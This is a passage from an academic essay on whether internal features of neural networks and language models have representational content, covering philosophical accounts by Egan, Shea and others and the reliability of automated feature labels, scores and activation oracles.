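In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan answers that the cue or the movement is one of the things that determine content, not the content itself, and that its relation to the vehicle belongs to the theory. The theory leaves out the further step of choosing one correlate as what the vehicle is about, because that choice depends partly on the theorist's aims. She accepts that provisional content attributions help scientists find vehicles, but denies that this makes content an essential property of those vehicles. She adds that theorists want their theories to hold even where a particular gloss does not apply. Induction heads in language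 models are a good example, since their copying rule applies to random strings that are not about anything.

Egan answers the philosopher William Bechtel in a similar way. Bechtel argues that neuroscientists set out to discover what cells represent, and his example is the rat's place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular location. Egan thinks the achievement was finding out which conditions make a cell fire and how its firing guides the rat. She regards the statement that the cell represents the location as a convenient summary of those findings.

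Interpretability research partly supports Egan. Training a probe is close to what Mace and Roskies describe, because the researcher starts from a chosen property. But a sparse autoencoder finds its directions without one, and researchers label them afterwards, so content is not always needed to find candidate vehicles. Mace and Roskies could reply that researchers then choose between dictionaries partly by whether the features make sense to people, and so rely on content at that stage. They also concede that a finished theory might describe some neural tissue in purely causal language. Since most work on language models is far from finished, researchers will keep relying on content attributions for now, whichever side is right about the finished theory.

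A different challenge is that some finished explanations may include content. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts Egan's tests for whether content belongs to a theory and argues that content passes them in Chang and Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition. In his view, the study identifies neural states by their contents, and what the brain itself can encode and decode determines those contents. He claims this only for some parts of neuroscience, so content could still be a gloss elsewhere even if he is right.

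### Numbers, presidents and altered pictures

Other critics attack the mathematical contents. Facchin, in *Troubles with mathematical contents*, imagines a machine that adds numbers from 1 to 9. One could equally interpret its states as American presidents in order of office, so that 7 + 9 = 16 becomes Jackson and Harrison yielding Lincoln. The causal transitions are identical under both interpretations, so Facchin sees no principled reason to say that the machine represents numbers.

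In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir presses a related argument about circuits that seem to compute two functions at once. According to Shagrir, Egan's book dismisses deviant interpretations, such as lists of presidents, because they explain nothing. Mathematical content is there to characterise the causal organisation, and they don't help with that. This reply is sensible, but it means that the numbers are also chosen for their usefulness. Egan seems willing to accept this, since she writes in her precis that all content attribution has a pragmatic rationale and that there is little point in asking whether a structure really represents a specific vector. Orlandi wonders whether mathematical content should then be called content. A weight of seven grams is not about the number seven, and a mapping from neural states to numbers may be no different. Egan could probably give up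 the word "content" here without losing much.

Facchin's other argument concerns networks directly. A change to a picture that is too small for people to notice can make an image classifier give the wrong label with high confidence, and the same altered picture often causes errors in other classifiers with different weights and designs. Engineers know what function each classifier computes, yet these errors surprised them. The classifiers also share errors even though the numbers inside them differ, so Facchin concludes that mathematical contents cannot explain the pattern. The explanations he cites seem to need ordinary content. Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that classifiers rely on patterns in pictures that predict the right label but can be disrupted by tiny changes. Zhou and Firestone, also in 2019, found that people could guess a machine's wrong label well above chance. They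 suggested that classifiers do not distinguish between looking like an object and appearing to be that object.

The argument is weaker than it looks. Engineers can know a classifier's weights without knowing its algorithm, so they may not have had all of what Egan calls the theory. Ilyas and colleagues' proposal is also largely about correlations between patterns and labels, which belong in the ecological component. Facchin doubts that this component can help, because the errors carry over between classifiers trained on different pictures, but different collections of photographs can contain the same correlations. Zhou and Firestone's suggestion is harder to restate without content, since it concerns what a classifier takes a picture to show.

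### Explaining something already described in terms of content

In the comments on Egan's precis, a reader, Wolfgang, objected that scientists start from an ability, such as catching prey, that they already describe in terms of content. He thought the distinction between theory and gloss fails because even picking out a "prey-catching mechanism" is an interpretation. Egan agreed that scientists describe the ability in terms of content but denied that they must explain it in those terms. Her longer paper draws an analogy with biochemistry, which explains life through molecular processes that involve nothing distinctively alive.

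Egan's reply is convincing, but it makes the gloss more important than the word suggests. A circuit-level account of a chatbot's dishonest answers might mention only features and their effects, but without a gloss nobody could tell that it was about dishonesty. Egan accepts that a theory needs a gloss to connect it to such everyday concepts. She criticises the linguist Noam Chomsky, who regards talk of content as informal presentation, for neglecting the everyday questions that a theory of the mind has to answer.

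### What a research team would do differently

If Egan is right, a team that knows what activates a feature and what the feature changes should decide what the label is for instead of running more experiments to find out what the feature really represents. Suppose a feature is active both when a user insults someone and when a newspaper article quotes an insult. "Insult" is a good label for a tool that searches documents, but a filter for abusive users that relied on it would wrongly flag the article. A public database could keep both "insult" and a narrower label such as "quoted or direct insult", with the purpose of each. A score for an automatic labelling method would mean little without a stated purpose for the labels.

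The view also affects what to do when a model moves to a new setting. Suppose a feature responded to bank fraud in the training text but responds mostly to routine refunds in a company's own documents. If training determines content, the feature still represents fraud and is now often wrong, which is a reason to repair the model. On Egan's account, the company could instead relabel the feature "refund" for its own documents, provided the new correlation is reliable.

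On this view, a developer's statement that a feature represents fraud would add no evidence beyond the record of what the feature responds to and what it affects. An auditor should instead request that record and the range of inputs it covers.

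## The view that content is part of the explanation

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, accepts that every system has a causal description without content, in which inputs cause internal changes and these cause outputs. But people also want to know how a system manages to deal with things outside it. According to Shea, it succeeds partly because its internal states represent those things correctly, and its failures often occur because they represent something incorrectly.

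### Success and error

One of Shea's examples is a monkey that has learned to choose the fuller of two buckets for a reward. Its brain has a register for each bucket that becomes more active the more objects the bucket contains, and the monkey takes the bucket whose register is more active. One could trace the firing of its neurons from eye to arm without mentioning numbers. But the fact that the monkey regularly gets the fuller bucket concerns the buckets as well as its neurons. Shea explains this fact by saying that the monkey carries out an algorithm in which it totals the objects in each bucket, compares the totals and chooses the larger. The firing counts as carrying out this algorithm because the registers' activity correlates with the numbers of objects. If one register is too active for the number of objects in its bucket, the monkey has misrepresented that number and may choose wrongly.

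"Success" here means achieving the outcome specified by a system's task function, whether or not that outcome is good. A system has a task function if it robustly produces some outcome in varied circumstances and a suitable process has stabilised this behaviour. The process can be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival. In a reply to reviewers of *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea points out that stabbing someone in the heart can be successful behaviour in this sense.

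Content also helps to predict which errors will occur together. Suppose a language model has a feature that is normally active on text about Paris, France, and a user asks for advice on a trip to Paris, Texas. If the feature becomes active anyway, the model may recommend a cruise on the Seine, give prices in euros and suggest learning some French. These mistakes fit together because each would be good advice for a trip to France. The earlier step that recognised the word "Paris" is still correct. Shea expects this pattern wherever representations are real parts of a system, since an error affects the later steps that depend on it but not the earlier ones.

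The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a stronger claim with his slogan "no computation without representation", which means that a process is a computation only if its states stand for something. The network that adds on a clock is a difficult case for this claim, because deciding whether its tokens stand for numbers or hours would add nothing to the explanation of how it gets its answers. Shea's argument doesn't depend on Fodor's claim. Shea reserves the word "algorithm" for operations on representations, but only for convenience. He doesn't claim that explanations with content are indispensable, because his argument only needs them to be better than the alternatives.

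### Representations and links in a chain

The philosopher William Ramsey challenged theorists to show that an internal state serves as a representation and is not merely a link in a causal chain. In his example of a rifle, pulling the trigger releases the firing pin, which ignites the charge and sends out the bullet. Saying that the moving pin represents that someone has pulled the trigger, and that it instructs the cartridge to fire, would only redescribe the same chain of events.

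The pin does carry information about the finger, but that is not enough. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* notes that every link between stimulus and response in a typical case of animal behaviour carries information about the environment. Ramsey thought that symbol-based theories of the mind generally met his challenge and newer theories generally did not. The challenge is fair for language models, since any feature that affects an answer is at least a link between the prompt and the answer.

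Shea replies that the two descriptions no longer match in more complex systems. Many different inputs can lead to the same internal state, and what they have in common may be something more distant than the inputs themselves. The Paris feature might respond to "the French capital", "the city where the Bastille stood" and "Parigi", which have almost nothing in common as strings of tokens. It might then contribute to answers as different as "the Seine" and "about two million people". A purely internal account can list every route into and out of the feature, but it omits the fact that they all have to do with one city, which helps explain why the connections are useful together. Williams and colleagues likewise describe the content of a vehicle as what makes sense of the causal interactions between vehicles.

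This reply may also explain why structural description works so well for networks that perform artificial tasks. The clock network computes the same angle for many sums, but those sums share only their answer, so the explanation doesn't have to refer to anything in the world beyond the tokens. Explanations of induction heads don't have to either.

Shea's theory implies that the firing pin represents nothing, because the rifle has no robustly produced outcome of the right kind. But he thinks that scientists discover representations even in simple systems whose behaviour can be explained causally, without mentioning content. He compares this with dark moths in a dark forest. One can explain why dark moths outnumber light ones by saying that birds eat the light ones, even though natural selection is still going on. This position is reasonable, but it means that showing that a feature has content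 doesn't show that an explanation needs it.

### What could make a feature stand for Paris

Misrepresentation can explain a failure only if something fixes the feature's content independently of its failures. Otherwise one could always redescribe a mistake as a correct response to something broader. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate the difficulty with a brain state that dogs normally cause but a horse can also cause in poor light. One could say that the state represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, or that it represents either dogs or horses seen in poor light and is always right. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

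The problem is serious for the simplest theory, on which a state represents whatever it carries information about. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that something is so only if the state, together with certain background conditions, guarantees it. Others require only that the state make it more probable. Suppose the Paris feature is active on 1,000 passages, of which 950 are about the French capital, 40 about Paris, Texas, and 10 about Paris, the prince of Troy. On the strict definition, the feature carries the information that a passage is about something or someone called Paris, but not that it is about the French capital. On the looser definition, it carries information about all three, and about France and tourism. Neither definition implies that the feature represents the French capital and is wrong on the other 50 passages.

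Dretske's remedy, as Goldstein and Levinstein describe it in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), was to count only the information a state carries at the end of a learning period, so that later activity can be mistaken. This helps only if the feature no longer responds to the wrong Paris by the end of training, which is a lot to expect of a neural network.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy the informational condition. Their main example is Othello-GPT, where probes read the state of each square from the network's activity with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. They also argue that language models meet conditions from other theories: the models' internal states affect their output, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. This is decent evidence that such models represent something,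 but much weaker evidence about what a particular feature represents, because the theories can assign different contents to the same feature.

Teleosemantic theories hold that a state represents what it has the function of carrying information about. Standard versions derive this function from the state's history, usually natural selection, but Shea also allows learning from feedback, which lets the theory apply to neural networks. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière have argued for applying this kind of approach to language models. Suppose the Paris feature developed because it improved the network's output on passages about the French capital, while its activity on the other 50 passages did not help. Its activations on those 50 passages are then errors, however regularly they occur.

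The same reasoning partly answers Egan's question about what a frog's internal state represents. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, follows Shea in asking what stabilised the frog's habit of snapping at small dark moving things. Catching them stabilised the habit only because they tended to be flies, or nutritious. This gives a principled reason to reject "small dark moving thing" as the content. But Williams's wording leaves open whether the content is "fly" or "food", so a function that comes from history may still not pick out a single content.

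### Words or things

It is also unclear whether the Paris feature represents the city or only the word. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two people on separate islands who communicate by telegraph. An octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually replies in place of one islander. It can answer a message about coconuts, but it has never encountered a coconut. Bender and Koller argued that a model with access only to text is in the same position. The argument doesn't apply directly to models that also process pictures, such as Claude 3 Sonnet, but it suggests that text alone provides little connection between words and the things they refer to.

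People often talk about things that are absent, past, false or fictional. Williams sees this as a serious obstacle to the reply that a feature correlates with a word, which correlates with a thing. A novel in which Paris is under water contains plenty of text about a flood, but that text is not evidence of a real one.

If a model's functions come from training, they depend on what the training rewarded. Most language models are first trained to predict the next token in a text, even when the text is false or silly. Many then undergo reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare the model's answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its ratings are used to adjust the model. According to Williams, the first stage gives a model the task of producing probable text, while the second can give it the task of producing true and relevant answers. Coelho Mollo and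 Millière reached a similar conclusion.

Williams illustrates the difference by supposing that Poland has moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków but hardly anyone has heard. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write.

On this account, the Paris feature in a model trained only on prediction may have no function beyond tracking how people use a word. But Williams allows exceptions. To continue a text by someone with poor geography, a model might first represent the real capital and then choose a wrong answer. Prediction would then depend on representing the world. Human feedback may also not fully train a model to track the facts. If the people comparing answers believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, their preferences will reward "Sydney". A defender of the account could call this an error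 in the training, but would then have to explain why the model's task is to tell the truth rather than to give answers that people approve of.

A text-only model might also represent the world through structural correspondence. Two structures correspond if their members can be paired so that relations in one match relations in the other. The standard example is the rat's place cells. Cells for neighbouring places tend to excite one another, and on several models of route planning the rat's brain uses these connections to find short paths. In a language model, the members could be points in activation space, and the Paris feature would represent whatever has the matching position in the other structure. If the other structure is geography, the feature would represent the capital of France, which is north-west of Lyon and south-east of London.

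Such matches are easy to find, so a match alone proves little. Williams remarks that distances in a frog's brain might happen to match those between asteroids in a distant galaxy. He therefore also requires that the internal relations affect the system's processing and that its success depend on how good the match is. He cites a 2024 study by Jack Merullo and colleagues on the first condition. The study found that certain models answer questions about capitals by adding a particular vector to their activations. Adding the vector from the step that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw" also turned "China" into "Beijing", although the intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

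The second condition is harder to test because word use has its own structure. In ordinary text, "Paris" is probably related to "France" much as "Warsaw" is to "Poland". A model's internal map could therefore match geography only because it matches the statistics of city names. Williams proposes to separate the two using countries whose most frequently mentioned city is probably not the capital, such as Australia and Nigeria. Researchers would adjust a layer to fit the true capitals more closely, then adjust it to fit the word statistics more closely, and see which change improves the model's performance more.

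A 2023 experiment by Yida Chen and colleagues came fairly close to this. They moved two models' activity towards or away from the correct latitude and longitude of a city in the prompt. Moving it away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, and moving it closer helped a little. The researchers did not compare this with the effect of changing how well the activity fit word statistics. Williams also objects that both models had learned only to predict text, so their success should be measured by the probability of their answers rather than their truth. The experiment is good evidence that the models used the spatial structure, but weak evidence that the structure represented places rather than patterns in their names.

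### When people put a model to a new use

The accounts considered so far rely mainly on what happened in training. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues that AI systems are artefacts and that their functions come at least partly from the intentions of the people who design, deploy and use them. A chatbot that people deploy to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it learned only to predict text. A part of the chatbot that contributes to this larger function has its own deployment function, which is whatever it does to contribute.

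One objection is that engineers rarely know what the parts of a neural network do, so they can hardly intend them to do it. The abstract's response uses the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form structures that resist fractures. The Romans did not know this, but they wanted concrete that would last in the sea, so according to the abstract, forming those structures was a function of the minerals. In the same way, the Paris feature could have the function of carrying information about the city if this helps a chatbot answer its users correctly. If the feature fails to carry that information, it misrepresents.

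The best argument for deployment functions is that they suit the purposes of interpretability research. People who look inside a model usually want to know why it fails at its present job, whatever its training rewarded. However, a general-purpose model has many jobs at once. It can answer one person's question about Paris and help another write a novel in which Paris is under water. A feature for Paris then has either several contents or a content only relative to a use. This brings the account closer to Egan's view that content depends on purpose, but the purposes that matter here are those of the people who use the system, not those who explain it, so a researcher can be wrong about them.

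Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, also look outside the network, but at a longer history. They imagine a system called SmartCredit, which gives a mortgage applicant, Lucie, a score of 550. Lucie wants to know what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the calculations, but these don't answer her question. It then tells her that the network learned to match the scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. With other training data, the same initial network could have learned to judge people's political affiliation or favourite films.

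Cappelen and Dever draw on Saul Kripke's theory of names. According to this theory, "Paris" refers to the city because speakers have passed the name on in a chain going back to people who used it for that place. A speaker can refer to Paris while knowing almost nothing about it. Cappelen and Dever argue that existing theories of this kind are too closely tied to human beings, and they adapt these theories to AI systems.

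Two networks with identical weights could both respond to red octagons, one in our world and the other in a world where red octagons mark post offices. On an approach like Cappelen and Dever's, the first can be a stop-sign detector because people trained it on pictures they had classified as stop signs, and because traffic law and drivers' habits make those objects stop signs. The second detects post-office signs, even though nothing inside the networks distinguishes them.

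If this approach extends to internal features, the Paris feature can represent the city without any human feedback, because the word in the training text already refers to the city. This is an attractive answer to the octopus example, but it may attribute content to too many features. A feature that only recognises the spelling of "Paris" is also connected to the city through the word, and it would be odd to say that it represents a place. The account therefore needs some condition on how the network uses the feature.

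Suppose a travel company takes a model trained only to predict text and, without retraining it, uses it to answer customers' questions. The accounts differ on what the model's Paris feature represents.

| What fixes content | Before the company uses the model | After the company deploys it |
|---|---|---|
| Carried information | Several things at once, including the word and the topic | Still several things, but they may change with the customers' questions |
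| Functions from training | The word, unless prediction depended on tracking the city | No change |
| Structural correspondence, with success set by training | The city or the word, depending on which match helped prediction | No change |
| Deployment functions | The word, if people use the model only to predict text | The city, if the feature helps to give correct answers |
| History and social practice | The city | The city, at least until a different practice takes hold |

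On any of these accounts, the company would want to correct a wrong answer, but the diagnosis of the error could differ. The model's internal states may be accurate about words if training determines their content, in which case the mistake was to use a text predictor for a task that requires facts. If deployment determines their content, the same states may now misrepresent the world.

### Facts outside the network

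All these accounts make content depend partly on something outside the network. What a feature carries information about depends on the inputs, and its functions depend on how people trained the model or how they use it. Structural correspondence requires a second structure to compare with the internal one. If any such account is right, analyzing weights and activations alone cannot establish what a feature represents.

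Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment is an extreme case. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact copy of a human being. As Landau and Keren explain, the copy works just as the original does but has no history of evolution or learning. On the classical teleosemantic view, its states therefore represent nothing. Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first, but thinks he can acquire it by interacting with his surroundings and learning from the results.

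A working language model will almost never arise by chance, but engineers can change a model's weights directly. Suppose someone edits a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Because the new internal state did not develop through being rewarded in training, a theory that bases content on training must either explain the state's content through its connections to older states or imply that it has none yet. The second option is awkward because the state appears to be a clear case of misrepresentation.

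Comparing networks with one another doesn't remove the need for outside facts. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that the internal patterns of large models become more alike because the models increasingly capture the same underlying reality. Their evidence was that different models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Landau and Keren rightly object that this shows a shared organisation but not what the shared patterns represent. Two models could agree closely because both have captured the same facts about cities, or the same habits of people who write about cities.

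Internal analysis can still rule out many content attributions. If removing the Paris feature never changes what a model writes, the feature cannot get its content from contributing to the model's success. Jacqueline Harding's criteria for representation in language models include a similar requirement, that the system use the information. But researchers need more than a model's weights to apply the theories based on training. They also need to know what text the model learned from and what feedback it received.

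### Correlation without content

Someone who thinks structural description is enough can accept that outside facts matter and still reject content. On this view, the monkey usually chooses the fuller bucket because its registers correlate with the numbers of objects. It chooses the wrong one when a register is more active than it normally is for that number. The Paris feature helps with questions about Paris because it is usually active on text about the French capital, and it leads to advice about the Seine when it is also active on a question about Texas. These explanations cover both success and failure without attributing content to the registers or the feature.

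This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that content is something beyond a system's causes, correlations and history. It is less effective against Shea, because he explains content in terms of those same things. Making this reply also means giving up part of the original view, because if correlations with the environment help explain success, internal structure does not explain it alone.

The monkey's registers probably correlate with the weight of the buckets as well as with the number of objects. An explanation of the monkey's success has to single out the correlation with number, because the training rewarded choosing the larger number and the monkey's brain compares the registers to make that choice. On Shea's theory, these facts make the registers represent number. A structuralist who accepts all of them disagrees with Shea only about using the word "represent".

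Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, offers the structuralist a better reason to avoid the word "representation". He argues that talk of representation helps scientists use the structure of one domain as a model of another. One of his examples is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device that calculated the movements of the sun and moon. Researchers describe a pin that moves in a slot in terms of an irregularity in the moon's motion. This helps them work out how the device functions, whether or not the pin represents the moon in any strict sense.

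Richmond's account weakens one common argument for content. If calling something "the Paris feature" helps researchers find its connections, this may show only that geography is a useful model of that part of the network. But the account doesn't fully answer the argument from success and error. Suppose the pin in the ancient device wears down and the pointer drifts from the moon's position. A causal model of the gears can predict the drift, but to explain why the drift is a fault, one also has to say that the device was for tracking the moon. Richmond could accept that the device had this purpose without calling the pin a representation, just as a structuralist could accept that the Paris feature was useful for one Paris and misleading about another. On this point the dispute with Shea is largely about words, because both sides would need the same facts about the world outside the network.

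## How features are given labels, and how reliable the labels are

Most claims about what a feature in a large model stands for start as a label that another language model wrote. Researchers can inspect a few hundred features by hand, but not the 34 million in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, so they have automated both writing and checking the labels.

### From examples to a label

To label a feature, a researcher runs the network on a large body of text, records the feature's activity on every token, and collects the passages on which it was most active. A person or a language model reads these passages and writes a label, which is a short description of what they have in common, such as "days of the week". Another language model, given the label but not the feature's activity, then predicts how the feature responds to new passages. The closer the predictions are to the recorded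 activity, the higher the label's score.

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write and score labels for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model. Most of the labels scored poorly, and GPT-4's labels were worse than those people wrote. Asking GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and revise its labels helped. Later researchers have mostly applied the procedure to the features of sparse autoencoders, which tend to be easier to describe than neurons.

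The procedure assumes that each feature has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation, which *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* calls the monosemanticity assumption. The procedure can't do much to test this assumption, because a language model prompted for a description will give one whether or not the feature has a single meaning.

### Simulation and detection

Bills and colleagues scored labels by simulation. The second model predicts how strongly the feature activates on each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) proposed tests that need less. In detection, the second model only predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it receives passages with certain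 words marked and predicts whether the marked words fit the label.

The two main scores can differ widely. Suppose a feature is strongly active on text about chess and weakly active on text about other contests. Its top examples are all about chess, so its label is "chess". For simplicity, each passage in this test has a single activity value.

| Test passages | Actual activity | Activity predicted from "chess" |
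|---|---|---|
| Two about chess | 9 each | 9 each |
| Four about tennis matches and elections | 1 each | 0 each |
| Four about the weather | 0 each | 0 each |

The label misses four of the six active passages, but its simulation score is almost perfect, at 0.99, because large values dominate a correlation. Detection counts every miss equally and gives 6 out of 10. Both scores would be perfect without the four weakly active passages. If the two chess passages were removed instead, detection would give 4 out of 8, which is no better than guessing.

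A detection score therefore depends heavily on how researchers choose the active passages. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 passages, 100 about chess at strength 9 and 900 about other contests at strength 1. A test uses ten active and ten inactive passages. If the ten active passages are the strongest, the label "chess" scores 100 per cent. If researchers draw them in proportion to strength, as *Sparse Transformer* (2026) does, roughly five will be about chess and the score will be about 75 per cent. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) draws its active passages from ten bands of strength. If each band holds a tenth of the active passages and supplies one to the test, only one of the ten will be about chess and the score will be 55 per cent.

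Real features show the same tendency. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that scores were significantly lower on randomly chosen text than on a mixture of random text and top examples, though the autoencoder's features still beat the alternatives. Weak activity usually has little effect on a model's output, so someone steering the model can often ignore it, but it matters for an alarm that should go off whenever a feature is active at all.

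### Labels that are too broad

The chess label is too narrow, but the usual tests are even worse at catching labels that are too broad. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) shows this with an imagined neuron that is active on "2000" but not on "2001" and is labelled "year 2000 and 2001". Bills and colleagues' score used ten passages, five of them top examples and five random. If one passage in a thousand mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five random passages mentions it is about half a per cent, so the half-wrong label will almost always get a perfect score.

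Huang and colleagues tested whether neurons respond to text that fits their labels, and whether the labels fit the text that activates the neurons. They took 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. For the first test, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put them into sentences, and the researchers checked whether the neuron responded. For the second, they searched a large collection of text for words that activated each neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether these fit the label. On average, the neurons responded to 64 per cent of the items that fit their labels, and the labels covered 50 per cent of the items that activated the neurons. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

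These were the best labels out of more than 300,000, so the result casts doubt on the original score. The new measure's correlation of −0.1 with that score is weaker evidence against it, because all 300 labels had scored between 0.8 and 1, which left little variation to correlate. The labels were also for single neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated things, so the percentages probably don't apply to sparse autoencoders. The study's method of writing new sentences to fit a label does apply to them, but few later papers use it.

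Some labels are too vague to test properly. Huang and colleagues ask, for example, whether the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" covers the question mark. More than 30 per cent of the labels in Bills and colleagues' collection contain the words "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest writing labels in an existing formal language, such as a programming language, and *Semantic Regexes* offers a structured language designed for labels. Labels are meant to help people understand features, however, and a formal label may be harder to understand even though it is easier to check.

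### Labels that depend on the text

A label also depends on which text the researcher searched. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) demonstrated this with BERT, an earlier language model from Google. Within one collection of text, the sentences that most activated a neuron in the final layer seemed to share a clear theme, but a different collection suggested a different theme for the same neuron. Directions that combined several neurons had the same problem. The paper attributes the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activation space and partly to the narrow range of possible sentences in any common text collection. Similarly, if a collection had no text about chess, the chess feature's top examples would be about tennis and elections, and a researcher would label it "contests".

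The paper's advice was to use several collections. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested how much this and other choices matter for sparse autoencoders. They used two language models, with 160 million and 8 billion parameters, and aimed for about 250 features in each experiment. They changed one step of the procedure at a time and calculated how consistent each feature's score remained. On this measure, 1 means that every feature kept the same score throughout, and a value near 0 means that the differences between features were mostly noise.

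| What changed | Simulation (smaller / larger model) | Detection (smaller / larger model) |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 |
| Language model that wrote the label | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 |
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 |
| Random draw of active examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 |

The low values for different collections are partly expected, since a feature for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia. That does not explain the last row, where drawing a new set of examples from the same text reshuffled the scores almost completely. The ten features that scored best by simulation or detection on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict. The labels remained similar in meaning even when their scores varied a lot, so comparing labels would not have revealed this instability.

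Average scores varied much less. In the smaller model, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections, which suggests that a large difference between averages can be meaningful. *Sparse Transformer*, for example, reports an average score of 0.866 for 100 neurons of a network that lets only a few neurons be active at once, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary network that predicts text equally well. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to sampling. But a paper that reports an excellent score for one selected feature from a single draw gives almost no evidence about that feature. Differences between types of sparse autoencoder are usually small, and van der Ben and colleagues found that the choices in the table affected scores more than the type of autoencoder did.

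### Labels based on output

All the labels discussed so far describe what activates a feature. They leave out how that activity affects the rest of the network, as OpenAI pointed out when it announced Bills and colleagues' work. A neuron that is active on full stops might cause the next word to start with a capital letter, or it might help the network count sentences. The label "full stops" would be accurate in both cases and get the same score.

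Researchers can instead base a label on how the feature affects the output. One way is to multiply the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the network's final activations into scores for each possible next token. This gives a list of tokens that the feature directly promotes. Another is to steer the network with the feature and list the tokens whose probability rises most. A language model then describes what the listed tokens have in common. For the neuron active on full stops, a list such as "The", "He" and "In" would suggest that it promotes tokens that start with a capital letter. The first method works poorly for features in early layers, which affect the output mainly through later layers.

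A feature's input-based and output-based labels often differ because one describes what activates the feature and the other describes its effect on the output. For example, a feature in a late layer might be active after "The capital of France is" and raise the score of "Paris". Its input-based label would be something like "questions about the French capital" and its output-based label would be "the word Paris", and both would be correct. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports that output-based labels are often more abstract than input-based labels for the same feature, and that combining the two sometimes suggests a meaning that neither gives alone. Combining the methods also worked best for predicting both what activates a feature and what it does. For steering, the paper recommends output-based labels, which makes sense because a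 person who turns up a feature wants to know how the output will change.

Labeling a feature by its inputs means assuming that it stands for whatever activates it, much as the simplest informational theories do. Labeling it by its outputs means assuming that it stands for whatever it causes, and the label can then look more like an instruction than a description. An instruction such as "Start the next word with a capital" can't be false, even if it isn't followed, so a feature with only this content could not misrepresent anything. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is a persuasive example partly because its inputs and effects suggest the same label.

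### Translating activations into sentences

A newer group of methods doesn't use features. In 2024, Pan and colleagues proposed LatentQA, in which a language model learns to answer questions about another model's activations. Early versions of these methods each did one narrow job, such as describing how a model represents its user. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains models to answer any question about activations in ordinary language.

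*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes an activation oracle as a copy of the model under study with a small set of additional, trainable weights. Its prompt contains a question, such as "What game is this about?", and one placeholder token for each token of the text being studied. Researchers run the original model on the text, save its activations at one layer, and insert them at the placeholders. They train the oracle on three kinds of task: holding conversations about activations, answering yes-or-no questions, and predicting the words just before or after a given stretch of activations. The prediction task needs no human answers, so researchers can make as much training material as they like.

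The main difficulty is telling whether an answer reflects the original model's knowledge or the oracle's own. If the text describes a bishop taking a knight, the oracle might recover the words "bishop" and "knight" from the activations and infer that the game is chess. The answer would then be correct even if the original model had not made that inference. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this a text-inversion confound and says that it makes oracles hard to evaluate. A good test therefore uses questions that cannbe answered from the text. *Activation Oracles* does this by testing for information that models acquired through further training, although the oracle was not trained on activations from such models. Even a correct answer on such a test shows only that the information is in the activations, as a successful probe does, and the model might not be using it.

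An oracle's failure to mention a concept is even less conclusive than its answers, because the concept may be present in the activations without the oracle being able to put it into words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* draws this distinction and describes blind spots in which an oracle fails to report particular concepts. *Building Better Activation Oracles* tries to reduce these problems with better training conversations, activations from several layers, text that the model itself has written, and a stronger signal at the placeholders, but claims only partial improvement.

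Oracle methods assume more about content than labels do. They assume that an ordinary sentence can express what an activation represents, and that this content fits the kind of answer the oracle learned to give. Many of those answers describe the text, so an oracle's output may resemble what a reader would say about a passage even when the network uses quite different categories. The oracle also attributes content to a whole stretch of activity without identifying which part of it carries that content. A sentence such as "the model thinks the user is a teenager" has the form of a belief report only because oracles answer in sentences.

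### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested label scores on networks with random weights. They made these networks from trained language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replacing each weight matrix with random numbers that had the same average and spread. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of both the trained and the random networks, and had a language model with 70 billion parameters label 100 features from each autoencoder and score the labels, mainly by fuzzing.

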